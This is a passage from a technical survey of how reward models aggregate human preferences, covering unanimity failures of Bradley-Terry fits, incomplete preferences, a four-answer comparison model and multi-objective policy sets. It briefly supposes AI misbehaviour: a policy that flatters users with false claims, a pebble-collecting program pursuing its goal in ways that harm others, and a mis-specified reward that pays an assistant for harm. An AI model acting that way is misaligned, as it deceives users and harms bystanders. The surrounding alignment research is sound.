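Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with a one-voter example. The voter has the vector (0.5, 1) and ranks three responses, a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.1, 0.1). Their scores are 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so the ranking is a, c, b. The developers fit a reward vector, which must have length 1, to the three comparisons.

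The best fit is about (0.998, 0.055). It scores b at 0 and c at about −0.094, which reverses the voter's preference between them. The table shows why by comparing the fitted vector with the voter's own vector shortened to length 1.

| Comparison | Penalty with the voter's direction | Penalty with the fitted direction |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.494 | 0.314 |
| a over c | 0.512 | 0.289 |
| c over b | 0.671 | 0.741 |
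| Total | 1.677 | 1.344 |

The Bradley-Terry penalty keeps falling as a correct lead grows. Response a is far from the other two, so turning the vector toward a greatly increases its lead in two comparisons and reduces their penalties by about 0.40 in total. Responses b and c are so close together that ranking them in the wrong order adds only 0.07. Without the limit on length, the developers could keep the voter's direction and lengthen the vector until all three penalties were almost zero. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit to a budget, and under it, comparisons between distant responses have the most influence on the vector's direction.

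Disagreement among voters creates a similar limit even if the developers set none. If some voters prefer a to b and others prefer b to a, the total penalty includes both log(1 + exp(−lead)) and log(1 + exp(lead)), so a large lead in either direction makes one of these terms large. If 60 percent prefer a, the best lead for this pair alone is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and a larger lead makes the fit worse. When voters disagree about comparisons in enough different directions, the reward vector cannot grow past a certain length without increasing the penalty. All the comparisons, including the ones on which everyone agrees, must share this limited length.

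Large groups of people rarely agree completely. But Hollender and Kraiczy suggest treating each principle an assistant should follow as a voter, so that helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness each rank the responses. With only three voters, unanimity is common. Failing to respect it would mean giving the higher reward to a response that is worse on all three counts.

### Repairs and their conditions

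Ge and colleagues propose replacing the fit with a voting rule. A response's Copeland score is the number of other responses it beats by a majority. Their rule gives first place to the response with the highest Copeland score among those that some linear reward could rank first without reversing any unanimous preference. It keeps that response in first place and fills the remaining places in the same way. The resulting ranking satisfies both axioms. The check for unanimous preferences is essential because Ge and colleagues also prove that no rule for linear rewards can satisfy unanimity if it uses only which response the majority prefers in each pair.

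The rule assumes that each voter's ranking matches some linear reward. Otherwise there may be no linear reward that respects all the unanimous preferences, in which case, Nasipuri and colleagues note, the rule returns nothing. In their example, three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can rank them only in that order or its reverse, so it cannot put the middle response first even if everyone prefers it. Ranking 2,000 responses with the rule may also require solving about two million small optimization problems. Ge and colleagues present the rule as a theoretical result and do not report training a model with it.

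Hollender and Kraiczy prove that both axioms can still fail with a more flexible reward, namely a polynomial of any fixed degree. Unanimity can also fail for a neural network with one hidden layer whose width is fixed at two or more, given a suitable limit on its parameters. Their polynomial example has two voters who care only about the first feature and one who cares only about the second, so it does not depend on negative weights.

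Each example is designed to make a model of a particular size fail. The example for degree 2 has 8 responses, and the one for degree 10 has 112. A model flexible enough to give every response in the data its own score would satisfy unanimity on that data, but not necessarily on new responses. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the failure extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The theorems show that failures are possible but not how common they are.

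Changing the data works better, at least in theory. Hollender and Kraiczy also prove that a fitted linear reward satisfies unanimity on every possible comparison, including those not in the data, under three conditions. The differences between compared responses must point equally often in every direction, they must all have the same length, and at least two voters' vectors must point in different directions. A voter's penalty then depends only on the length of the reward vector and its angle to the voter's own vector. If the reward vector reversed a unanimous preference, turning it toward that preference would reduce every voter's penalty, so it could not be the best fit.

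Developers can equalize the lengths by rescaling each difference before fitting. In the one-voter example, this is just enough to rank c above b again, but the two remaining comparisons still pull the vector toward a. Covering the directions evenly is harder and may require new comparisons. It is also not enough on its own, as Hollender and Kraiczy show with an example where unanimity fails when only the lengths vary.

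Even ideal data does not guarantee majority consistency, and Hollender and Kraiczy question whether that property is desirable. Suppose every voter has one of two vectors. Majority consistency then requires the reward to follow the larger group completely, however small its lead, and to switch as soon as the other group becomes larger, though many people would prefer a compromise.

In October 2026, Nasipuri and colleagues proposed leaving the data unchanged and correcting the reward instead. Their method adds a separate correction to each response's linear score, choosing the smallest total correction that satisfies both axioms. When the majority preferences form a cycle, it drops some of them but keeps every unanimous one. A solution always exists. The corrections apply only to responses in the data, so a model can use only the linear part to score new responses. A second version therefore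 also penalizes the linear part for comparisons it gets wrong.

They tested this on 500 questions, with five people ranking four AI-written statements for each. An ordinary linear Bradley-Terry reward reversed 17.5 percent of the majority and unanimous preferences, while the linear part of the new reward reversed 1.4 percent. For unanimous preferences alone, the rate fell from 2.2 to 0.4 percent. So the failure that Ge and colleagues predicted occurs in real data, though not often. The improvement may be smaller in practice, because these percentages cover the same preferences that the program used to choose the reward, not preferences about new statements.

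### Bad weights and the limits of a single score

The unanimity failures come from how developers fit the weights. A weighted reward can match every unanimous preference if its vector is a sum of the voters' own vectors, each multiplied by a positive number. The preferred response scores higher under each voter's vector, so it also scores higher under the sum. In the one-voter example, the voter's own vector (0.5, 1) ranks all three responses correctly. Requiring the fitted weights to be positive would not have helped, because both entries of the fitted vector (0.998, 0.055) are already positive.

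Harsanyi's theorem supports this kind of sum. Developers can calculate it by estimating each person's weights separately and averaging them, instead of fitting one reward to everyone's comparisons. If the estimates are accurate, the result satisfies unanimity. They would need enough answers from every person, and would still have to decide how much each person counts and what units to measure each person's values in.

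Other problems remain even with perfect estimates. Suppose three policies, X, Y and Z, each score 1 on a different one of three objectives and 0 on the other two. Three users have the following weights.

| User | Weight on X's objective | Weight on Y's objective | Weight on Z's objective | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | X, Y, Z |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Y, Z, X |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Z, X, Y |

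Two of the three users prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. This is a Condorcet cycle. No single score can match all three majorities, because X would have to score higher than Y, Y higher than Z, and Z higher than X. A cycle can't occur with only two objectives and an odd number of linear users. Each pair of policies ties at no more than one value of w, so the majority always agrees with the user with the median weight.

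Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use a cycle with the same two-to-one majorities to separate two sources of error in a reward model in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. One is information that the features leave out. If two responses have the same features, the model must predict an even split between them, even if people clearly prefer one. The other is disagreement that no single score can express. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a two-thirds majority requires a score difference of log 2, or about 0.69. The three differences around the cycle would then add up to about 2.08, but for any set of scores they must add up to zero. The best fit gives X, Y and Z equal scores and predicts an even split for every pair.

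Dong and colleagues prove that these two errors add up exactly to the gap between the model's penalty and the lowest possible penalty. More detailed features reduce the first error but can increase the second by separating responses that the model previously treated as identical and exposing cycles among them. In experiments with simulated data and three real datasets, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A model need not use the extra features, so they don't rule out a good reward. The result probably reflects limits on how the models were fitted.

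The cycle need not be a problem for someone who accepts Harsanyi's premises, since they don't require the overall ranking to follow majorities. Averaging the three users' weights gives one third for each objective, so X, Y and Z are equally good. For people who think majorities should decide, neither better fitting nor letting users vote on policies directly will help, because two of the three users will prefer some other mixture to any policy the developers deploy, whether it is X, Y, Z or a mixture of them.

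## When people cannot rank two outcomes

Averaging people's weights assumes that each person has weights. A user who cannot decide between policies A and C might have a weight on helpfulness of exactly 0.6, where the two tie. But the user might not have an exact weight, in which case asking more questions will not reveal one.

### The completeness axiom

The completeness axiom of expected utility theory requires that, for any two lotteries, a person finds the first at least as good as the second, or the second at least as good as the first. If both are true, the person is indifferent.

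Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, considers completeness perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. It requires a person to prefer one of any two outcomes or be indifferent between them. People break the other axioms too, but Aumann finds completeness hard to accept even as an ideal. Some choices are hypothetical ones that a person will never face, and others are too complex to judge by intuition. People may also have only rough preferences. In Aumann's example, someone prefers a cup of cocoa to a gamble with a 75 percent chance of coffee and a 25 percent chance of tea. They prefer the gamble if the chances are reversed, but they are unwilling to name the exact probability at which their preference changes.

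The method for finding one person's weights searched for such a point by comparing policy B with policy A played at various probabilities. Suppose a user cannot rank B against A played with any probability from 0.3 to 0.6. The search stops at its first guess in that range, 1/2, and returns a weight of 0.67 on helpfulness. But every weight from 0.63 to 0.77 fits the user's preferences equally well.

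One argument for completeness is that people with incomplete preferences can lose out through a series of trades. Suppose a user who cannot rank A and C swaps C for A. They then swap A for a worse version of C that scores 0.58 on both objectives, which they also cannot rank against A, and end up with something worse than they started with. However, incomplete preferences permit these swaps but do not require them. A user who refuses anything worse than an option they have already given up avoids the loss without needing an exact weight.

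### Telling incomparability from indifference

Someone who has no preference between two outcomes may find them equally good or may be unable to compare them. Philosophers distinguish the two cases with the small-improvement test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's example of a person who could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinetist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one. It doesn't seem to be, so the two careers are not equally good.

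We can apply the test to two users of the four-policy assistant, neither of whom prefers A or C. The first has a weight of exactly 0.6, so both policies are worth 0.6, and raising C's scores from 0.6 to 0.61 makes this user prefer C. The second prefers one policy to another only if its weighted sum is higher at every weight from 0.5 to 0.7. C is ahead by 0.6 to 0.5 at a weight of 0.5, and A is ahead by 0.7 to 0.6 at a weight of 0.7. Raising C's scores to 0.61 changes neither result, so this user still has no preference. Both of C's scores would have to rise above 0.7 for the user to prefer C, or fall below 0.5 for the user to prefer A. The size of the improvement needed therefore shows how wide the range of weights is.

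The improvement has to be large enough for the person to notice. Otherwise, someone who is indifferent between the two outcomes will seem unable to compare them. The test also assumes that anything better than C is better than anything exactly as good as C. Someone who is certain that any two outcomes can be compared could reject that assumption instead.

### Uncertainty as a rival explanation

A person who is merely uncertain gives the same answers. Suppose a user's weight is either 0.5 or 0.7, but the user does not know which. This user cannot say whether A is better than C, even after a small improvement to C, yet one of the policies is better for them. The user has a single weighting, and the developers only need to help them discover it. *The small improvement argument* (2008) raises the related objection that the test cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness in the meaning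 of "better than" and "equally as good as".

*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) distinguishes indecision about facts, where a person has one utility function but cannot settle on the probabilities, from indecision about values, where the probabilities are settled but the person has several utility functions. Developers can easily rule out uncertainty about the facts as the cause if the user is still undecided after being told exactly what each policy does.

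Uncertainty about one's own values is harder to detect. The developers could ask again after the user has had time to think or has tried both policies. If an exact weight exists, the range of questions the user cannot answer should shrink. If the range does not shrink, that is evidence of incomparability but not proof, because people can remain uncertain about their values indefinitely. In either case, developers cannot optimize for a weight that no question or experience reveals.

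*Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Drago, Bianconi and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people could put off a choice. Tversky and Shafir found in 1992 that people do this more often when the options conflict, and Dhar found in 1997 that they also do it when the options are similarly attractive. In a 2022 study by Costa-Gomes and colleagues, people who could defer chose more consistently than people who had to choose, and a model with incomplete preferences explained their behavior better than standard rational choice. These results are a good reason to let people decline to choose, but they don't settle why people decline, because someone who is only uncertain about their ranking will also choose inconsistently when forced to guess.

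### A set of utility functions

When von Neumann and Morgenstern developed expected utility theory in the 1940s, they suggested that dropping completeness would lead to "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they did not work it out. Aumann showed that much of the theory survives with a single utility function. The function gives a higher number to whatever the person prefers, but a higher number no longer implies a preference. (Aumann (1964) corrected two of the original theorems, which needed stronger assumptions.)

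Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, replaced the single function with a set of functions U. They proved that a person's preferences satisfy the theory's other axioms exactly when there is a set U for which

p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U

p and q are lotteries, and E_p[u] is the average of u under p. Besides transitivity, the two main axioms are independence and continuity. Independence requires that mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not reverse a preference. Continuity requires that if every lottery in one sequence is at least as good as the corresponding lottery in another, the first sequence's limit is at least as good as the second's. The theorem also has a technical condition on the set of possible outcomes, which any finite set satisfies.

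If every function in U is a weighted sum of the objectives, U amounts to a set of weightings. The person prefers one policy to another when it scores at least as high under every weighting in the set and higher under at least one. Their preferences are complete if the set contains only one weighting, and they match Pareto dominance if it contains all of them. The user with weights from 0.5 to 0.7 is between these extremes.

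For this user, C is better than B and D at both ends of the range, and so everywhere in between. The user cannot rank A and C, or their mixtures. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1997 that when preferences are incomplete, it is rational to choose any option that no other option beats. Here those options are A, C and their mixtures, so the user's preferences lead to a set of policies instead of a single best one.

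As Dubra and colleagues point out, maximizing one utility function of Aumann's kind finds one unbeaten option, while finding all of them takes the whole set of utility functions. If the developers train only at w = 0.55, they get C, and the user cannot name a policy they would prefer. But training at w = 0.65 would have produced A, which is just as defensible. The developers' choice of w decides between A and C, a choice the user's preferences leave open, and nobody can tell from w = 0.55 alone that A was also acceptable.

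Developers can find the set of unbeaten options with ordinary training. Evren (2012) proves that if the set of utility functions meets certain conditions and mixtures are available, optimizing one function at a time finds every unbeaten option. For this user, developers would train at weights from 0.5 to 0.7, which finds A and C but not B. If mixtures are not allowed, this method can miss some unbeaten options. For example, it misses D for a user with weights from 0.2 to 0.6, because D is not the best policy at any weight, even though no other policy beats it.

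### Four possible answers

To learn from people who cannot compare two outcomes, developers need a model of when those people will say so. Drago and colleagues proposed one in July 2026 and revised it in October. Their model allows four answers to each comparison query: the first run is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or the person cannot compare them.

Let δ be the list of the first run's leads over the second on each of the d objectives. The model gives each answer a score, and an answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score.

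| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| First is better | (δ₁ + … + δ_d)/2 |
| Second is better | −(δ₁ + … + δ_d)/2 |
| Equally good | α |
| Cannot be compared | γ√d × (standard deviation of δ) + β |

The standard deviation measures how much the leads differ. It is zero if one run leads by the same amount on every objective, and large if each run is far ahead on a different one. With two objectives, the last score simplifies to γ|δ₁ − δ₂|/√2 + β. The constants α and β adjust how often people give the last two answers, and γ is their sensitivity to conflict. Without the last two answers, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry with the sum of the objectives as its score.

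As an example, we use the values that Drago and colleagues gave their simulated expert, α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 1/2, and score the assistant from 0 to 10. A scores (10, 0) and C scores (6, 6). We add an inferior policy F that scores (2, 2), and assume each policy produces a run with exactly its listed scores.

Subtracting C's values from A's gives (4, −6). Half the sum is −1, so "prefer A" has a score of −1 and "prefer C" has a score of 1. "Equally good" has a score of 1, and "cannot be compared" has a score of 0.5 × 10/√2, or about 3.54. The exponentials of these scores are 0.37, 2.72, 2.72 and 34.31, which add up to 40.12. Dividing each by the total gives the first row of the table.

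| Pair | First is better | Second is better | Equally good | Cannot be compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C (conflicting) | 0.9% | 6.8% | 6.8% | 85.5% |
| C and F (clear) | 93.6% | 0.03% | 4.7% | 1.7% |

Conflict does not always lead to incomparability in this model. If a run leads by 10 on one objective and trails by 1 on the other, its score for "first is better" is 4.5, compared with 3.89 for "cannot be compared". With two objectives and β = 0, a preference for the first run is more likely than incomparability exactly when the first run has the higher weighted sum at every weight from

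1/2 − γ/√2 to 1/2 + γ/√2

With γ = 1/2, the range is 0.15 to 0.85. The model is therefore a noisy version of a person with a set of weightings, and γ determines how wide the set is. When γ reaches 1/√2 (about 0.71), the set includes every possible weighting.

The July version had no γ and gave clear preferences lower scores, so "cannot be compared" could be the more likely answer even when one run was better on both objectives. The October version prevents this with a suitable γ, but only for two or three objectives. With four or more, no value of γ satisfies all of the researchers' requirements.

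### Why the loss cannot be convex

Developers fit the model by minimizing a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability of each recorded answer. The Bradley-Terry penalty is a convex function of the lead. When the scores are linear in the model's parameters, it therefore has no local minimum worse than the best fit, so training that keeps lowering the penalty ends at the best fit. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no suitable four-answer model has this property.

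A suitable model must meet four conditions. If the first run is far ahead on every objective, the most likely answer must be that the first is better, and likewise for the second. If the runs are identical, the most likely answer must be "equally good". If each run is far ahead on a different objective, the most likely answer must be "cannot be compared".

The proof assumes that such a model exists with a convex penalty for every answer, and derives a contradiction. It uses pairs in which the first run leads by x on one objective and trails by x on the other, as x goes from very negative to very positive.

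1. At both extremes, "cannot be compared" is the most likely of four answers, so its probability is above 1/4 and its penalty approaches a finite limit. A convex curve with finite limits at both ends is flat, so this answer has the same probability p at every x.
2. At x = 0, "equally good" is more likely than p. The two probabilities add up to at most 1, so p is below 1/2.
3. The probability of "equally good" must fall to zero at both extremes. If it did not, its penalty would have a finite limit at one end, and a convex curve can only fall or stay level on the way to a finite limit. "Equally good" would then be at least as likely at that extreme as at x = 0, and so more likely than p. This contradicts the condition for conflicting runs.
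4. At the extremes, the two preferences therefore share the remaining probability, 1 − p. Each is less likely than p, so the other must be above 1 − 2p, which is positive. Their penalties also have finite limits at both ends, so their probabilities are constant too.
5. The other three probabilities are constant, so the probability of "equally good" must also be constant. It is zero at the extremes and therefore zero everywhere, but it was supposed to be the most likely answer at x = 0.

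For more than two objectives, the same argument works along any line where some objectives rise as others fall.

Training can therefore get stuck at a fit that is not the best. Drago and colleagues show that at the best fit, the error in the predicted answer probabilities falls at least as fast as 1/√N, where N is the number of answers. If training stops at another fit, their bound has an extra term that more data does not reduce. In the October version, they show that with two objectives, developers can avoid getting stuck by solving a finite number of convex problems and keeping the best solution. They have no efficient method for three objectives.

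### What the answers reveal about the objectives

Even with unlimited answers and a perfect fit, we cannot fully recover the objectives. The ratio of the two preference probabilities gives the sum of the objectives, but the frequency of "cannot be compared" gives only the difference between the leads multiplied by γ. If we double that difference, keep the sum fixed and halve γ, every answer is as likely as before. For example, a lead of (9, −11) with γ = 1/4 produces the same four probabilities as A's lead of (4, −6) over C with γ = 1/2.

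Developers therefore have to supply γ themselves. If they choose the right value and there are two objectives, the answers determine both rewards, except for a constant added to each and which objective is listed first. This requires sufficiently varied comparisons and rewards that are linear in known features. Training on the learned rewards with every possible weighting then gives the same policies as training on the true ones.

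If the assistant's developers set γ to half its true value, the first learned objective will be 1.5 times helpfulness minus 0.5 times harmlessness, so putting all the weight on it would reward the assistant for doing harm. If they set γ too high, the learned objectives will be too similar, and the weights will cover only the middle of the Pareto front.

With three objectives, certain blends of the true rewards also produce the same answers as the true rewards themselves, even if γ is right. Rotating the three objectives around the direction in which all of them improve equally does not change any answer, so a weighting of the learned objectives corresponds to a rotated weighting of the true ones. The largest circle that fits in the triangle of possible weights covers about 60 percent of its area. Weightings inside this circle stay in the triangle when rotated, so they still lead to weakly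 Pareto-optimal policies. A weighting outside it may rotate to one with a negative weight, so the guarantee there is only approximate. With more than three objectives, the guarantees become empty. Drago and colleagues conjecture that this is an inherent limit of having only four answers.

The model also assumes that the number of objectives is known. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) proves that finding the smallest number that fits a person's preferences is NP-hard. Counting the options that a person cannot compare doesn't help find this number, because two objectives that rank the options in opposite orders can make any number of options incomparable.

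Some preferences need three objectives to represent them. Suppose three options, X, Y and Z, each have one good quality, and three more, XY, YZ and XZ, each have two. The person prefers an option with two qualities to either of those qualities alone, but cannot compare X with YZ, Y with XZ, or Z with XY. Since the person cannot compare X with YZ, some objective must rank X above YZ. That objective ranks XZ above X, X above YZ, and YZ above Y, so it cannot also rank Y above XZ. Similarly, it cannot rank Z above XY. Each of the three incomparable pairs therefore needs its own objective.

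### What discarding "can't decide" loses

Developers who fit an ordinary reward model usually discard answers that say two outcomes cannot be compared, as Christiano and colleagues did. They keep answers of "equally good" and count each as half a preference for each outcome. In the example, they would discard 85.5 percent of the answers about A and C. With ties split this way, C gets 70 percent of the remaining preferences, so a Bradley-Terry fit gives C a lead of about 0.86. The reward model then predicts that people will choose C 70 percent of the time, although people favored C in fewer than 7 percent of all the answers.

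More data would not correct this. In the four-answer model, only the frequency of "cannot compare" answers contains information about how the objectives differ, because the relative odds of the other three answers depend only on the sum of the objectives and the constant α. Recording the "cannot compare" answers as ties is no better, because a tie means that A and C are about equally good. A slight improvement to C should then make a person prefer it, but a person who cannot compare the two still has no preference after the improvement.

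Drago and colleagues showed this in the July version with 2,000 comparisons from a five-by-five grid with three objectives. They tried standard models that discarded incomparable pairs and one that counted them as ties. Each learned a single reward, which represented one combination of the objectives and could not be used to explore the front.

No one has yet tested the four-answer model on people. In the experiments, a simulated expert gave answers drawn from the same model that the researchers then fitted. In a control task with two costs, the learned front had 86 percent of the true front's hypervolume with 1,000 answers and 96 percent with 5,000, but the margins of error were over 20 percentage points. The October version has only a grid example, in which the learner received the expert's true γ. The learner recovered the rewards closely with two objectives, but with three, part of the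 penalty for approaching obstacles ended up in the rewards learned for the other two objectives, as the theory predicts.

The researchers knew of no dataset that offered people "equally good" and "cannot be compared" as separate answers. The "can't decide" option in the walking-robot study described earlier combines the two. A first test would offer four answers: the first outcome is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they cannot be compared. It would also include pairs where one outcome is slightly improved. The results could show whether people say "cannot be compared" mainly when objectives conflict, and whether they still say it after the improvement.

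## Leaving the choice open

If a user cannot rank A and C, or a group disagrees about them, asking more questions before training may never produce a weighting that suits everyone. Developers can instead train a set of policies and let someone choose one later. The argument for this has three premises. Developers do not know the right trade-off when they train, because preferences differ between people and change over time. People judge better when they can see the real options. Switching between trained policies requires no retraining.

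### How well the premises hold

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue that nobody can be expected to specify an AI system's rewards correctly in one attempt. Their example is a self-driving car that should save time and energy without harming passengers, other people, animals or property. The engineers who train the car are probably not ethicists or lawyers, and may not be responsible for it once it is on the road. Whoever is responsible needs to see which trade-offs are available. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley point out in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that priorities can also change quickly, and give climate change, animal rights and public health as examples.

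Few people would dispute this premise, but it does not by itself favor training a set, because a developer can retrain when preferences change. If they change once a year, one more training run may cost less than preparing for every weighting. A set is more useful when each user wants something different, or when a change has to take effect at once.

The premise about judgment is plausible but has less evidence. At least one of the Amsterdam traffic experts chose differently when the type of question changed, even with finished settings to choose from. Average scores such as (0.6, 0.6) also don't show which requests an assistant refuses.

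Whether developers can avoid retraining depends on what went wrong. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues propose a cycle in which the system learns a set of policies, runs one of them, and has a person or another program review the results. The response depends on what the review finds:

- **The trade-off was wrong.** The overseer selects another policy, with no new training.
- **The estimates of a policy's results were wrong.** The system needs more training.
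- **An objective was missing.** The developers have to change the system itself.

### The dispute over scalar reward

Such a set requires the program to learn about each objective separately. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) doubt that intelligent behavior requires such specialized learning. They hypothesize that maximizing a scalar reward (a single number) in a rich environment could produce every ability associated with intelligence. For example, a program rewarded for collecting round pebbles might have to understand tides, invent tools and persuade people to help. They note that a single number can represent a weighted combination of objectives or a person's feedback. They treat multi-objective learning as a special case and prefer to work on the general problem, whose solution would also cover it. One of them, Richard Sutton, told multi-objective researchers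 in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

Vamplew and colleagues reply that scalar reward is the special case, since it is a vector with one entry. They also see the pebble collector as a warning that a capable program with one simple goal might pursue it in ways that harm everyone else. Their main mathematical objection is that weighted sums can miss good policies, which matters mainly when policies must be deterministic. They add that no single number can represent a strict priority, such as using helpfulness only to break ties in harmlessness. This is true if the number must rank every possible pair of value vectors, but in a finite task, a small enough weight on helpfulness still yields the best policy for someone with that priority, which for the assistant is B.

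Requirements such as "as much helpfulness as possible, provided total harmlessness reaches a minimum" are harder to express as a single reward. The running harmlessness total can pass the minimum and later drop below it, so nobody can calculate the combined reward until the run ends. Vamplew and colleagues point out that the program gets no reward before then, which slows learning. The program also has to track the separate totals to act well, so there is little reason to withhold the separate rewards from it.

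A reader of an essay on multi-objective learning by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert put the dispute more simply. If V is the vector of values and S is the function that combines them, the program maximizes S(V), which is ordinary reinforcement learning with a complicated objective. The reader named two benefits that a single number cannot provide. A person can inspect V, and can change S while the program is running. For example, a robot could report that going left takes a few seconds longer but halves the chance of hitting someone. With only a combined score, it could report only that left scored higher. Both benefits concern people's control over a system, not its intelligence. Silver and colleagues could therefore be right about intelligence even if separate rewards are better for serving people whose values differ.

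In a 2025 essay quoted in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could combine signals from the environment into one reward that depends on the user's goal. This narrows the difference between the two approaches because the reward can change with the user. But a program that has learned only from the old reward needs experience with the new one before it can adapt, while a program that has already learned the whole Pareto front can switch immediately.

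### Changing policies in response to a frown

Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Alignment*, propose that the system do the switching itself. It starts with a default policy, watches how the user reacts through signals such as facial expressions and tone of voice, and selects another policy if the user seems unhappy. It can also store a preferred policy for each user. In one version, the weight on objective i changes by

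αᵢ × reaction × (observed reward − ideal reward) − τᵢ

where αᵢ sets the size of the change and τᵢ is a threshold.

Suppose the assistant starts with equal weights, so it follows C and scores 0.6 on both objectives. The user's ideal scores are 1 for helpfulness and 0.6 for harmlessness. A frown counts as a reaction of −1, α is 0.5 and τ is zero. The first frown adds 0.2 to the weight on helpfulness, which becomes 0.58 after rescaling. C is still the best policy. A second frown raises the weight to 0.65, and the assistant switches to A, which scores 0 on harmlessness. Harland and colleagues suggest moving along the front in small steps instead.

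The formula also needs the user's ideal rewards, which are much of what the system is trying to learn. Without them, a frown would not show which objective caused it. The paper proposes the method without testing it and acknowledges that the system can correct its behavior only after something has gone wrong. The system may also keep lagging behind users, because they change their behavior as they learn how it works. And a reaction reflects only the interests of the person in the conversation, so someone who wants help with a crime will frown when the system refuses.

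### What the developers have already decided

If the trade-off is chosen later, users still have to answer comparisons or react to unsatisfactory replies. Those who do neither keep the default policy, whose trade-off the developers chose.

The developers also choose the list of objectives. Suppose policy C often flatters users with false claims, while policy G never does but scores only (0.55, 0.55) on helpfulness and harmlessness. C dominates G on these two objectives, so training discards G. A user who cares about honesty cannot recover G by changing the weights, because they apply only to helpfulness and harmlessness. In their 2024 overview, Vamplew and colleagues say that a system meant to serve a varied group must include every aspect of the problem that any member considers relevant. That list could be long, since one psychological theory lists ten basic values, but most multi-objective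 algorithms are efficient only for a few objectives. Smith and colleagues warn that a longer list may also make behavior harder to predict, because the number of ways the objectives can combine grows exponentially.

Smith and colleagues also think that someone has to set the relative scales of the objectives. Choosing later helps with part of this problem. If the developers score helpfulness from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, A, B and C still form a convex coverage set, and people who choose by looking at behavior are unaffected. But a default of equal weights now selects A instead of C. The definition of each objective matters even more. If the developers count long answers as helpful, they change the scores and therefore which policies are in the set.

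### Minimum levels

A user who gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 would choose policy A. The user gets the benefit, but much of the harm may fall on people outside the conversation who had no say in the choice. Developers can prevent this by setting a minimum for harmlessness and letting users choose only among policies that meet it.

With a minimum average harmlessness of 0.3, this user's best policy is an even mixture of A and C, which scores (0.8, 0.3). By the user's weights it is worth 0.7, compared with 0.8 for A. But half of the conversations would still follow A and score 0 for harmlessness. If every conversation must meet the minimum, the user gets C, worth 0.6. A company that advertises a minimum level of safety should therefore specify whether it applies to each conversation or only to the average.

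A minimum can also be too rigid. Once a program reaches its safety threshold, it maximizes only performance and gains nothing from further safety. Smith and colleagues tried a softer rule in which the penalty grows exponentially as an objective gets worse, while the reward for improvement gradually levels off. In BreakableBottles, a small test problem, their program found a solution faster than one with a threshold. But a soft penalty doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety. And if there are many objectives and the penalties are severe, the program may never act, because every action makes something worse. Smith and colleagues suggest that the program might then ask a person.

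Whichever rule the developers use, someone other than the user must decide how much harm is acceptable before the user chooses. Minimum levels therefore remove some of the flexibility that training a set was meant to provide.

### Small portfolios

A set can also be too large to inspect, as in the hardest of Regan and Boutilier's test problems. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, add that a Pareto front gives people no guidance on how to weigh its trade-offs. For decisions that affect several groups, they propose a small portfolio of policies that covers a family of fairness rules instead of every possible weighting.

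Suppose a policy gives N groups the positive rewards x₁, x₂ and so on. The p-mean of these rewards is

((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x_Nᵖ)/N)^(1/p)

At p = 1, the p-mean is the ordinary average. Lower values of p give more weight to worse-off groups. At p = 0, it is defined as the geometric mean, and as p approaches −∞, only the worst-off group counts. A portfolio is α-approximate if, for every p from −∞ to 1, it contains a policy whose p-mean is at least α times the best achievable.

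The algorithm starts at a p so low that the p-mean is at most 1/α times the worst-off group's reward. With four groups and α = 0.9, the starting p is about −13. It finds the best policy for that p, then looks for a higher p up to which the policy is still good enough. It repeats this from the new p until p reaches 1.

The portfolio stays small because the best achievable p-mean rises by a factor of at least 1/√α from each policy in it to the next. The total rise cannot exceed a factor of κ, the ratio of the highest possible reward to the lowest, so the number of policies is at most proportional to log κ / log(1/α). If κ is 100 and α is 0.9, the portfolio has at most 88 policies, regardless of the number of groups.

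The experiments needed far fewer policies. For each portfolio, the table shows the share of the best achievable p-mean that it reached at the value of p where this share was lowest. The last column shows the result for as many policies as in the largest portfolio, but with randomly chosen values of p.

| Task | One policy | Three policies | Largest portfolio | Random values of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
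| Disaster aid | 0.71 | 0.94 | 1.00 (5 policies) | 0.89 |
| Health calls | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 (7 policies) | 0.95 |
| Taxi routes | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.99 (10 policies) | 0.65 |

The health task uses data from an Indian nonprofit that calls mothers to keep them engaged with a health program. Staff can compare how each policy affects people of different ages and education levels. Finding the seven policies took 69 optimizations. A version that used only seven optimizations reached 0.99.

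In these experiments, the program chose from policies the researchers had already trained, so the shares do not show how close the portfolios came to the best possible policy. The p-mean also treats all groups alike, so staff who want to prioritize the poorest mothers, whatever happens to others, have no guarantee of finding a good policy in the portfolio.

### Choosing as a group

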